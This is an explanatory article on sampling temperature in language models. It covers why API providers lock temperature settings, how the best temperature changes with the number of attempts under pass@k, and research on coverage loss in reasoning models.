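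The watermark isn't necessarily the reason for the locks, and no provider is known to have said that it is. Anthropic's general lock came four months before it announced the watermark, and OpenAI's lock on o1 came almost two years before. The dates alone don't rule out the motive, since companies knew well in advance that the EU would require them to mark generated text. Google's history is stronger evidence against that motive. As Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* notes, Google DeepMind has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, yet Gemini models released long after that still accepted other temperatures. Anthropic also added the watermark to Sonnet 4.6 with a warning, when it could have locked that model's settings too.

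### Simplicity, copying and misuse

A provider with one fixed configuration has less to test and fewer complaints to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 can write up to 128,000 tokens in a response at $20 per million, so a response that loops until it reaches the limit costs the customer $2.56 and is probably useless. The sampling locks also arrived alongside other simplifications. Google began ignoring temperature and stopped accepting prefill on the same two models, and Anthropic replaced exact thinking budgets with a few effort levels. These changes are consistent with wanting an API that is easier to support, though neither company has said that this was its aim.

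Preventing copying is a less convincing motive for fixing the temperature. A competitor can train a model on another model's outputs, and the reasoning is especially valuable for this. Anthropic already protects Claude's reasoning in other ways. Its API returns a summary in place of the full reasoning, which Anthropic's guide to extended thinking describes as a way to prevent misuse, without specifying what kind. Anthropic also says that on Opus 5.5 the API may refuse requests that push the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer. A fixed temperature adds little to these measures, because a copier can still collect as many answers as the account allows. Preventing copying is a more convincing motive for OpenAI's refusal to return log-probabilities, since a list of probabilities contains much more information about a model than one sampled token.

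Developers test safety training mainly at default settings, so a lock also stops customers from using settings where a model's behaviour is less well known. But Anthropic hasn't unlocked the settings for the verified organisations that use Mythos 5.2, which suggests that this isn't the main purpose.

### Do the reasons fit the exceptions?

A good explanation should account for both where providers lock the settings and where they leave them open. OpenAI let callers set the temperature on GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, while Google only advised against changing it on Gemini 3. Anthropic locked the settings on Opus 4.7 even with reasoning off, which OpenRouter notes is the default.

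| Reason | Basis | Open with reasoning off (GPT-5.2) | Locked with reasoning off (Opus 4.7) | Advice only (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training temperature | Inferred from Google's wording | Good fit | Fits if training covered both modes | Good fit |
| Looping | Stated by Google | Good fit | Poor fit | Good fit |
| Prompting is a better control | Attributed to Anthropic by AI Beat | Poor fit | Good fit | Possible |
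| Watermark | Inferred | Poor fit | Good fit | Poor fit |
| Simpler support | Inferred | Poor fit | Good fit | Poor fit |
| Copying | Inferred | Fits if reasoning is the target | Weak fit | Poor fit |
| Misuse | Inferred | Poor fit | Good fit | Poor fit |

The two technical reasons explain the earlier restrictions well, since those applied only to reasoning. Pipis and colleagues found little looping in several models without long reasoning, so looping is a poor reason to lock sampling on Opus 4.7 when reasoning is off. Training could still be a reason if Anthropic also used reinforcement learning on answers without reasoning. A provider can also lock each mode at a different temperature, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5.

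Alibaba can't lock the sampling settings on Qwen3 because the model is open-weight, so we can't infer from its use of advice alone how strongly it opposes other settings. Google could have locked Gemini 3 from the start. Instead, it gave a technical reason for its advice, repeated it for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and let developers decide. When it began to ignore the settings on Gemini 3.6 Flash, it offered no new evidence of harm. Perhaps too many developers had disregarded the advice, or Google had decided that the settings were no longer worth supporting. The second seems more likely because the change also covered Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which does only minimal thinking by default and so has less long reasoning to protect.

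## Why does the best temperature depend on the number of attempts?

The best temperature can change with the number of attempts only when an evaluator averages over problems with different best temperatures, because the number of attempts changes how much each problem's success rate affects the average. For any one problem, the same temperature is best for one attempt and for a hundred. If *P*(*T*) is the problem's success rate in one attempt at temperature *T*, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − *P*(*T*))^*k*, which rises whenever *P*(*T*) rises.

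### Two problems

Suppose a test contains one easy problem and one hard one. The model solves the easy problem with probability 0.9 at temperature 0.2 and 0.7 at temperature 1. For the hard problem, the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.02.

| Attempts | Easy, at 0.2 | Easy, at 1 | Hard, at 0.2 | Hard, at 1 | Average, at 0.2 | Average, at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
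| 3 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The lower temperature gives better results with one attempt, but the higher one does better from the third attempt on. With 100 attempts, the model solves the easy problem at either temperature, so the results differ only on the hard problem. With 10,000 attempts, it solves both problems at either temperature, so the temperature no longer matters.

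The slope of the pass@k formula is *k*(1 − *P*)^(*k* − 1), so a small change in a problem's *P* changes its pass@k by that many times as much. With one attempt, this factor is 1 for every problem. With 100 attempts, it is about 91 for a problem with *P* = 0.001 and practically zero for one with *P* = 0.9. Raising the hard problem's success rate from 0.001 to 0.002 would add almost nine percentage points to its pass@100, while the same 0.001 increase on the easy problem would add practically nothing.

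This arithmetic shows that hard problems dominate as *k* grows. It doesn't show that they need a higher temperature, but there is reason to expect that they do. At temperature zero, a model always follows its most likely route. If that route is correct, the problem is easy at low temperatures and randomness can only hurt. If the route is wrong, the model needs some randomness to take a different one. Problems that remain unsolved after many attempts at a low temperature are mostly those where the most likely route is wrong.

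### Early results on code

The reversal in the example matches what Chen and colleagues found with Codex in 2021. For a version with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. They attributed this to the greater diversity of attempts at higher temperatures, since pass@k requires only one correct attempt. The added diversity helps when it includes a correct route that the model would almost never take at a low temperature, but not when it only produces different wrong answers.

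*Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022) reports similar values from another test of Codex on the same problems. The best temperatures were 0 and 0.2 for one attempt and 0.6 and 0.8 for ten or a hundred. The setup that did best with one attempt lost about 43 percentage points at pass@100. Each setup combined a temperature with a prompt wording, so temperature may not account for the whole loss.

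Later researchers sometimes adopted Chen and colleagues' values without retuning them for each model. *MultiPL-E* (2022), a multi-language programming benchmark, used 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for both pass@10 and pass@100 on three families of models. Those values came from one small Codex model and may not suit other models.

Brown and colleagues found that coverage often rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts. A single problem can't produce this curve, because its pass@k goes from 10% to 90% when the number of attempts grows about 22-fold. A steady rise over four orders of magnitude requires problems of widely varying difficulty, with a different group close to being solved at each stage. If those groups favour different temperatures, the best temperature will change as the number of attempts grows.

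### Why single attempts can look insensitive

With one attempt per problem, temperature often makes little difference. *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. Each model answered every question ten times at each temperature from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. No model's average accuracy changed significantly across this range. The paper tested temperatures above 1 only on GPT-3.5, whose text quickly became incoherent and whose accuracy reached zero at about 1.6.

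Renze and Guven recommend temperature 0 for problem solving because it makes results easier to reproduce without reducing accuracy. This is reasonable when scoring single attempts but bad for coverage, because further attempts at temperature 0 add nothing.

Their own data contain a hint of this. On two of ten exams, the analytic section of the law school test and the mathematics section of the SAT, GPT-3.5's accuracy on individual problems varied significantly with temperature while its average stayed about the same. At temperature 0, it tended to get a problem right every time or never. At higher temperatures, it more often got the same problem right on some attempts and wrong on others.

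Coverage can therefore change a lot with temperature even when the average for one attempt stays the same. Suppose a model always solves one problem and never solves another at temperature 0, but solves them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1. The average for one attempt is 50% at both temperatures. With ten attempts, coverage is still 50% at temperature 0 but 99.7% at temperature 1.

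Renze and Guven did not measure coverage, and lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions would have inflated it. They also warn that their results may not hold for other models or kinds of problem. None of their nine models was a reasoning model in the current sense, so their results are weak evidence about long chains of thought.

### Choosing a temperature for many attempts

Du, Yang and Welleck (2025) made the most direct comparison of fixed temperatures at a large number of attempts, in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*. They tested 13 open-weight models on programming problems and 13 on competition mathematics, with 256 attempts per problem at each temperature. For code, a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the unit tests, so the score equals coverage. For mathematics, the model's final answer was the most common answer among its attempts.

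The table shows how much accuracy the models lost on average at 128 attempts, compared with each model's own best temperature.

| Fixed temperature | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, any attempt correct | 22.5% | 10.7% | 5.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| Mathematics, majority vote | 8.6% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 3.1% | 7.2% |

Temperatures close to the best one reduce performance only slightly, but a very low temperature reduces it a lot. The best temperature is also somewhat lower for voting than for coverage. A model that finds the right answer in 2% of attempts will solve the problem by the coverage standard if it tries often enough, but the right answer will usually lose the vote to a more common wrong one. The two rows cover different tasks and mostly different models, so the voting rule may not explain the whole difference.

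Even under the vote, the best temperature rose with the number of attempts. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, it was low with few attempts and higher with more. The best range for this model and two related ones changed only slowly beyond 32 attempts.

The best temperature also depended on training. Du and colleagues suggest 0.9 to 1.1 for models with further training on the task, and 0.5 to 0.7 for more general models. Models that were less certain of their tokens on a task tended to do best at lower temperatures, with a correlation between uncertainty and best temperature of −0.90 in mathematics and −0.78 in code. Reasoning models get heavy training on mathematics and code, so they may tolerate higher temperatures on such problems, but this is an extrapolation from a study of models that had at most 9 billion parameters and wrote at most 1,024 tokens per answer.

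Du and colleagues also offer a simple model of why performance collapses when the temperature gets too high. At each step, there are a few proper tokens and a vast number of improper ones. In their simulation, 10 proper tokens compete with 30,000 improper ones that score about 10 points lower. If all the proper tokens score the same, the improper ones together receive the following share of the probability:

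| Temperature | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined share of improper tokens | 0.0006% | 0.2% | 12% | 42% |

Each improper token is unlikely, but there are so many that the model may still sample one. In the simulation, each mistake also raises the chance of another, for example from 12% to about 23%. The damage from mistakes therefore grows much faster than the temperature.

This gave Du and colleagues a way to choose a temperature without knowing any correct answers. They measured entropy, the model's average uncertainty about its next token, at a range of temperatures and looked for the point where it starts to rise sharply. Accuracy at the chosen temperature was within two percentage points of the best for 12 of 13 models in mathematics and 11 of 13 in code. The method requires sampling at many temperatures and reading the token probabilities, so an outside evaluator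 cannot use it on an API with a fixed temperature.

### Temperature profiles, problem by problem

Orly and colleagues measured whether hard problems favour higher temperatures by testing each problem separately, because averages over a whole test can't show this. They ran four open-weight models on LiveCodeBench (programming), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and Hi-ToM (multiple-choice questions about what characters in a story believe about one another's beliefs). For each problem, they typically drew 1,500 attempts at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2, which took about 14,000 GPU-hours in total.

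Nearly every temperature profile had a single peak. Some profiles were 1 at temperature zero and declined as the temperature rose. The others started at 0, rose to a peak at some positive temperature and fell again. Many of the easier problems in the second group peaked at a temperature just above zero, so a little randomness was enough to move the model off its wrong first choice.

The best single temperature for a whole test then depended on the number of attempts:

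| Test | Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-OSS 20B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| MATH-500 | GPT-OSS 20B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| MATH-500 | Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
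| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Hi-ToM | GPT-OSS 20B | 1.125 | 1.275 | 1.5 | 1.575 |
| Hi-ToM | Mistral 7B Instruct | 1.425 | 1.575 | 1.8 | 1.875 |
| Hi-ToM | Qwen3-8B | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Hi-ToM | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.575 |

In ten of the twelve cases, the best temperature was higher at 1,024 attempts than at one. In the other two, both on LiveCodeBench, it did not change.

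The Mistral results on LiveCodeBench closely resemble the two-problem example. With one attempt, the model solved 18.6% of problems at temperature 0.3 and 14.3% at temperature 1. With three attempts, the two temperatures were almost level, and with 512, the model solved 66.0% at temperature 0.3 and 89.1% at temperature 1. Qwen3-8B did about equally well at temperatures 0.1 (58.5%) and 1 (57.3%) with one attempt, but with 512 it solved 75.4% at temperature 0.1 and 95.5% at temperature 1. These percentages exclude problems that the model solved less than once in a thousand attempts at every temperature.

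The very high temperatures on Hi-ToM deserve less weight. Each question lists 15 options, and the grader accepted the first valid option in the response. A model that chose at random would pick the right one at least once in 16 attempts about 67% of the time. A temperature of 3 may have worked well for Qwen3-8B because it made the model guess more evenly, which has little to do with reasoning.

### Hardness and the efficient range

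To compare problems, Orly and colleagues define the hardness of a problem as

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln(1 - P)}$$

where *P* is the success rate at the problem's best temperature. This is the number of attempts that gives a success probability of 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%. The hard problem in the earlier example has *P* = 0.02 at temperature 1, so its hardness there is about 49.5. For small *P*, hardness is roughly 1/*P*.

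Evaluators had to choose the temperature more precisely for harder problems. A problem's efficient range is the set of temperatures at which the success rate is at least half its peak value. This range narrowed with hardness for every model on every test, but only logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in hardness narrowed it by roughly the same amount. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, that amount was about 0.39 units of temperature. For Mistral it was only 0.05, and hardness explained just 2% of the variation in the range's width between problems.

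The best temperature also tended to be higher for harder problems. This held for all four models on LiveCodeBench and Hi-ToM, excluding problems whose best temperature was near zero. On MATH-500, it held for every model except Qwen3-8B, whose average best temperature fell from 1.14 on the easier problems to 0.99 on the harder ones.

### One temperature or several?

If problems favour different temperatures, an evaluator could divide the attempts among several. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe had already reported substantial gains from doing so. Orly and colleagues worked out the best possible division. If *K*ⱼ attempts go to temperature *T*ⱼ, the share of *n* problems that remain unsolved is on average

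$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j}\left(1 - P_i(T_j)\right)^{K_j}$$

They searched for the values of *K*ⱼ that minimize this for a given total. The best mix beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some number of attempts. But most of that advantage disappeared when the single temperature could change with the number of attempts. For Mistral on LiveCodeBench, the best single temperature and the best mix were practically tied at 16, 256 and 1,024 attempts.

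A mix gains so little because it gives fewer attempts to each temperature. Suppose two problems each have a peak success rate of 2%, but at different temperatures, and neither can be solved at the other's best temperature. An evaluator who splits 100 attempts per problem evenly between the two temperatures has a 64% chance of solving each one. Making all 100 attempts at a temperature in between raises that chance to 70% if the success rate there is 1.2%, but lowers it to 55% if the rate is only 0.8%.

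When success rates are small, splitting attempts between two problems' best temperatures works better than using one compromise temperature only if each problem's success rate at its best temperature is more than twice its rate at the compromise. If success rates follow a bell-shaped curve across temperatures, so that each problem's best temperature also helps a little with the other problem, the threshold drops to about 1.65 times. The efficient temperature ranges for different problems overlap a good deal, so a compromise usually exists.

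Orly and colleagues add that an unnecessary split costs much more than a missed one, but their formula doesn't support this. If *P*_E is the peak rate and *P*_C the compromise rate, the advantage of splitting *K* attempts is approximately

$$e^{-K P_C} - e^{-K P_E/2}$$

Swapping *P*_C and *P*_E/2 changes the sign of this difference but not its size. The threshold still holds and is enough to explain why one well-chosen temperature performs so well.

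### Which problems decide the best temperature?

The second part of their explanation concerns hardness. In terms of *H*, pass@k is 1 − *e*^(−*k*/*H*). Problems much easier than *k* are solved at almost any reasonable temperature, and problems much harder than *k* remain unsolved at all of them. The gain from an extra attempt is greatest when *H* equals *k*. Relative to that maximum, it is

$$\frac{k}{H}\,e^{\,1-k/H}$$

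Changing the temperature has a similar effect, because when success rates are small, doubling *P* does nearly the same thing as doubling the number of attempts. With 100 attempts, the problems that matter most have a hardness of roughly 32 to 630. Outside this range, importance falls faster for easier problems than for harder ones. A problem of hardness 10 has only about 0.1% of the maximum weight, while one of hardness 1,000 still has 25%. An evaluator can therefore ignore easy problems almost completely, but still has to consider those that are somewhat too hard for the number of attempts.

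The best temperature should therefore depend mainly on *k*, and should be about the same for a test with a slightly different mix of difficulties. Orly and colleagues checked this by choosing a temperature on a whole test and applying it to parts of the test, such as a single subject or level of difficulty. This lost at least 10% in only 15 of 2,688 cases, all with four attempts or fewer. The median loss was below 0.1% on every test.

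The link between difficulty and temperature was much less reliable across subjects. When the researchers kept the same problems and gave moderately more weight to the harder ones, the best temperature never fell. But among parts of a test that differed from the whole in both difficulty and best temperature, the difference went in the predicted direction in only 807 of 1,526 cases, hardly better than chance. A problem's subject can evidently affect the best temperature as much as its difficulty does.

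### How far do these results reach?

Orly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few models and benchmarks, and they call for tests on the most capable systems. They also haven't proved that profiles must have a single peak. The smooth curves they fitted to each problem's results aren't evidence for this, because their fitting method allows only one peak. The stronger evidence is their report that the underlying measurements almost never clearly departed from a single peak.

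A larger limitation for reasoning models is that, on MATH-500 and Hi-ToM, both Qwen3 models ran with thinking mode off and GPT-OSS 20B had to start directly with its final answer. Those results therefore describe short answers. Long reasoning chains could respond differently because a small change in temperature affects many more steps.

They also left out every problem with a peak success rate below 0.001, because the data were too sparse to fit a reliable profile. An evaluator searching for a rare dangerous ability would care most about these problems. Such problems contribute little to average coverage at 1,024 attempts, but someone who made a million attempts could solve many of them.

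### Truncation puts a ceiling on coverage

Temperature changes how often a model finds an answer, but any temperature above zero leaves every token with some probability, so enough attempts will in principle produce any answer that fits within the length limit. Top-p and top-k set the probability of discarded tokens to zero. If every correct answer to a problem requires a discarded token at some point, the model can't solve that problem in any number of attempts.

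In the three-token example from the first section, suppose the only correct answer starts with C, the least likely token. The table gives the chance that at least one attempt starts with C.

| Setting | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 0.5% | 36% | nearly 100% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

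A low temperature makes C too rare for most evaluators to see in practice. More attempts can make up for a low temperature, but not for top-p.

A higher temperature can sometimes restore a token that top-p would discard, as it does for C at temperature 1.5. It can't restore a token that top-k discards, because temperature never changes the ranking. If a provider fixes both temperature and top-p, an evaluator can't raise the temperature to restore tokens under top-p either. The fixed temperature may mean an evaluator needs more attempts, while the fixed top-p can make some answers impossible to sample.

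The ceiling matters only if every correct line of reasoning requires a discarded token. Most ideas can be put in several ways, and a reasoning model may return to an approach that it passed over earlier. The number of attempts matters too. A top-p of 0.95 can discard a token with a probability of 4%. Without truncation, 100 attempts would have a 98% chance of including that token at least once. A top-p of 0.99 can discard only tokens with a probability of 1% or less. If an answer needs two separate tokens of 0.5% each, only about 1 attempt in 40,000 would contain both, so truncation would make almost no difference over a thousand attempts.

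Truncation can also raise coverage. In Du and colleagues' example with 30,000 improper tokens, a top-k of 20 would keep all 10 proper tokens and only 10 improper ones. At temperature 1.2, this would cut the improper tokens' share from 42% to about 0.02%. An evaluator could then use a higher temperature without filling the output with errors. With a limited number of attempts, that benefit may outweigh the loss of the few answers that truncation rules out.

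Published results on temperature may therefore depend on the truncation the researchers used. Chen and colleagues ran all their Codex tests with a top-p of 0.95, so their best temperature of 0.8 for a hundred attempts might have been different without it. Du and colleagues used a top-k of 20 for mathematics but no truncation for code, where high temperatures still did best. Failed attempts alone don't show that truncation has made a problem impossible, because a model with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would most likely also fail a thousand times in a row.

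## What have experiments on reasoning models found?

The comparisons in this section all use open-weight models, because researchers can set the temperature on them. In these experiments, temperature hardly changes the average success rate of a single attempt. It has a larger effect on coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one of several attempts, though some of the largest reported gains come from an uneven comparison.

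### Different temperatures solve different problems

Wu and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, at temperatures from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1. They used all 30 problems from each of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, 134 of the hardest from MATH-500, 175 from LiveCodeBench and 200 from Hi-ToM. Each model attempted each problem once at temperature 0 and 1,024 times at each of the other twelve temperatures.

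The table compares coverage from 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.6, the paper's default, with coverage from all attempts at all temperatures.

| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 → 66.7 | 73.3 → 80.0 | 97.0 → 97.8 | 32.6 → 40.0 | 93.0 → 95.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.0 → 73.3 | 66.7 → 76.7 | 95.5 → 98.5 | 36.0 → 40.0 | 83.0 → 92.0 |
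| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.7 → 50.0 | 43.3 → 50.0 | 92.5 → 95.5 | 29.7 → 35.4 | 37.0 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20.0 → 36.7 | 23.3 → 30.0 | 88.1 → 94.0 | 25.7 → 31.4 | 71.5 → 82.5 |

The average gain is 7.3 percentage points. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so Qwen3-4B's 13.3-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to four problems.

The models solve easy problems at every temperature and fail on some others at all of them. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to a few hard problems that a model solves at one temperature but not at another. Their example, also discussed in the first section, is an AIME 2025 problem about counting the zeros of sin(7π sin(5*x*)) between 0 and 2π. At temperature 0.7, Qwen3-4B solved it in 2 of 1,024 attempts, both times by reducing it to counting the solutions of sin(5*x*) = *k*/7. At 0.9, the model never found that step in 1,024 attempts and typically guessed from a list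 of approximate crossings.

The example is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, there would still be about a 13% chance that every attempt at 0.9 failed. Anyone who searches through 30 problems and twelve temperatures will find a few such contrasts by luck.

Lucky guesses are a smaller worry on AIME because Wu and colleagues checked for them. When a model got an AIME problem right in 32 or fewer of 1,024 attempts, they gave GPT-5 the full reasoning and human-written solutions, and used it to check whether the reasoning was logically valid. Only attempts that passed counted as correct. GPT-5 can misjudge a proof, but this standard is much stricter than matching a three-digit answer.

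The largest gain in the table, 18 points for Qwen3-1.7B, comes from Hi-ToM, whose results deserve less trust. Wu and colleagues say that weaker models occasionally solved these problems for spurious reasons, even though the grader required every intermediate belief to be right. The smallest model also scored nearly twice as high as the next smallest at temperature 0.6, which is hard to explain if the test measures reasoning.

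The main runs are also weaker evidence about long reasoning than the choice of models suggests. The paper mentions Qwen3's thinking mode only for a separate comparison, so thinking was probably off for the results in the table.

Wu and colleagues found no consistent link between higher temperatures and better reasoning. One AIME 2025 problem needed 128 attempts at temperature 1.1 and 256 at 0.7 before success was practically certain, but other problems favoured other temperatures. According to *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026), if a higher temperature helps harder problems proportionally at least as much as easier ones, the best temperature never falls as attempts increase, but a given test may not meet this condition.

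Low temperatures were nevertheless the easiest to leave out. When Wu and colleagues added temperatures for Qwen3-4B from the highest down, they reached full coverage with fewer temperatures than when they started from the lowest. They concluded that higher temperatures can also produce the solutions found at low ones. A reduced version of their method omits temperatures from 0.1 to 0.3 and stops sampling a problem once the same answer accounts for at least 80% of attempts at every temperature. This version saved 27% to 46% of the computation, depending on the model, and lowered average coverage by at most 2.6 points.

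### How much of the gain comes from extra attempts?

The mixture in the table had twelve times as many attempts as the baseline. If a model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts at every temperature, the baseline has a 40% chance of solving it and the mixture has a 99.8% chance, even though temperature has no effect.

Wu and colleagues compared a single temperature with a mixture of temperatures for one model on one test, using roughly equal numbers of attempts. In the single-temperature run mentioned in the first section, Qwen3-4B validly solved no more AIME 2025 problems with 13,312 attempts than with 1,024. The mixture scored 6.67 points higher, so extra attempts alone don't explain the whole gain from mixing temperatures for this model.

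But 6.67 points is half of the 13.3 in the main table. The long run appears to have used temperature 0.7, while the main baseline used 0.6. The simplest explanation is that raising the single temperature slightly was enough to solve two of the four extra problems.

The other two are weak evidence. If a problem has a success rate of 1 in 18,000 at every temperature, there is a 22% chance that all 13,312 attempts at one temperature fail and at least one of the 11,264 attempts at the others succeeds. A few problems that rare would be enough to produce the result even if temperature had no effect.

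Orly and colleagues found little benefit from mixing temperatures when they gave the mixture and a single temperature the same number of attempts and tuned the single temperature to that number. At 1,024 attempts, their best single temperatures for Qwen3-8B were well above the 0.6 that Wu and colleagues used.

Orly and colleagues also tested Wu and colleagues' proposal to split attempts evenly across temperatures. It did slightly worse than a finely tuned single temperature. The gap was small because some of the attempts always fall in a useful range, so an even split is a sensible choice when tuning isn't practical.

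The two papers' results may still conflict on the problems that models solve least often. Some of the hard problems behind Wu and colleagues' gains probably have success rates below 0.001, the cutoff Orly and colleagues used. If mixing has a large advantage on those problems, Orly and colleagues' data could not show it.

Someone who finds a rare correct solution must also recognise it. Wu and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B's uncertainty about its tokens and found that, on an easy problem, it was clearly lower in correct attempts than in wrong ones. On a hard problem, where only two of 1,024 attempts were correct, uncertainty did not distinguish those two from the rest. The model's confidence is therefore least useful for identifying correct solutions on hard problems, which are also the ones where mixing temperatures helps most.

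### Does training for reasoning reduce coverage?

Reinforcement learning raises the success rate of a single attempt, but it could also concentrate the model on a few approaches and make others too rare to find.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions of them trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They found that the base models could already produce the reasoning the trained models used, and that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on. Six popular training algorithms performed similarly. Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, could by contrast add new patterns of reasoning.

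On this view, a trained model does better than its base model with one attempt, but the base model matches or beats it when both get enough attempts. Temperature complicates the comparison because training changes how spread out the model's probabilities are, so the same temperature produces less variety in one model than in the other. A fair test would use the best temperature for each model at each number of attempts.

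Wen and colleagues (2025) objected that many of the base models' late successes are guesses, and that the trained models remain ahead once a checker removes those guesses. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also takes the opposing side. According to its full title, reinforcement learning with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

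Wu and colleagues tested this question with Polaris-4B-Preview, which its developers made by giving Qwen3-4B more reinforcement learning. Both models attempted the 30 AIME 2025 problems with thinking on, making 128 attempts per problem. Polaris ran at temperature 1.4, as its developers suggest, and Qwen3-4B ran at temperatures from 0 to 1.4. At a single temperature, Qwen3-4B narrowed the gap as the attempts increased but never closed it, which supports Wen and colleagues. When Wu and colleagues pooled Qwen3-4B's attempts across all temperatures, each model left three problems unsolved, two of which were the same.

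The tie overstates Qwen3-4B's performance, because it was sampled at many temperatures, apparently with 128 attempts at each, while Polaris was sampled at only one temperature. Qwen3-4B also already came with a thinking mode, so it was not a base model without reasoning training. The experiment shows that some of the apparent gain in ability from further training can come from making existing ability easier to elicit, but it can't show that the training added nothing.

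Anthropic's API never accepted temperatures above 1, even before the locks, so a caller could not have run a model like Polaris there at the higher temperature its developers recommend.

### Early decisions

In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) offer a narrower explanation for lost coverage. They argue that coverage shrinks at particular points where several continuations are reasonable and the training text takes one without giving a reason. The model can't learn how to choose, so it relies on irrelevant cues and becomes overconfident.

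They built a task to isolate this. Each problem defines variables through sums, such as *m* = *n* + 12, and the model must find the value of one of them, the target. Two chains of sums lead away from the starting variable, and only one reaches the target. Working forward therefore requires choosing a chain at the first step, while working backward from the target requires no choice. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B, on 6,400 such problems.

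The models trained on backward solutions soon solved nearly every problem, and their coverage stayed high. With forward solutions, success in one attempt rose throughout training, while coverage over larger numbers of attempts rose and then fell. By the end, the models were highly confident in their first step whether it was right or wrong. Reordering the equations could change which chain they picked.

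The loss of coverage disappeared when the researchers kept the forward order but added a line explaining why that chain was the right one, so the direction of the solution was not the cause. Qwen2.5-0.5B ended with 93% in one attempt and 100% in 32. As with the supervised training, reinforcement learning shrank coverage only for models that had learned from unexplained choices.

Something similar happened on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Half the training solutions were in ordinary language and half were Python programs. Coverage fell sharply late in training when each problem had only one kind of solution, but it fell much less when each problem had both.

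In finished reasoning models, the first word can be such a decision point. Nguyen and colleagues forced models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to begin their reasoning with different words. The choice of word changed accuracy by up to 20% and length by a factor of up to 5.8. The 8-billion-parameter model answered 116 when it had to add 66 and 50 in base 7 and its reasoning began with "First". When its reasoning began with "Okay", it checked its work and got the correct answer, 146. More checking did not always help. The 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly named Athens as the capital of Greece after a short chain that began with "The", but answered Thessaloniki after a long one that began with "Okay".

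This suggested a way to restore variety without raising the temperature. For each attempt, the researchers chose the first token uniformly at random from the eight most likely, then let the model continue as usual. They compared this with temperatures of 1.3 and 1.6 on GSM8K, using versions of the two small models saved at different stages of training. Each cell gives the results for random first tokens, temperature 1.3 and temperature 1.6, in that order.

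| Model | Rounds of training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 36%, 25%, 4% | 81%, 72%, 32% | 92%, 88%, 48% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4 | 42%, 40%, 27% | 82%, 81%, 74% | 92%, 93%, 88% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8 | 42%, 41%, 35% | 81%, 80%, 80% | 91%, 90%, 91% |
| EvoLM-1B | 1 | 8%, 5%, 2% | 47%, 39%, 20% | 72%, 66%, 33% |
| EvoLM-1B | 4 | 16%, 11%, 7% | 59%, 55%, 42% | 80%, 79%, 65% |
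| EvoLM-1B | 8 | 17%, 15%, 12% | 59%, 58%, 55% | 79%, 80%, 76% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that changing the first token works better than adding randomness at every token. The advantage is large after one round of training, but by the eighth it is at most two points over temperature 1.3, even though the later versions had lost coverage and most needed the help. The comparison also didn't include a lower temperature, such as 1 or 0.7, so it doesn't show whether 1.3 was better or worse than an ordinary setting.

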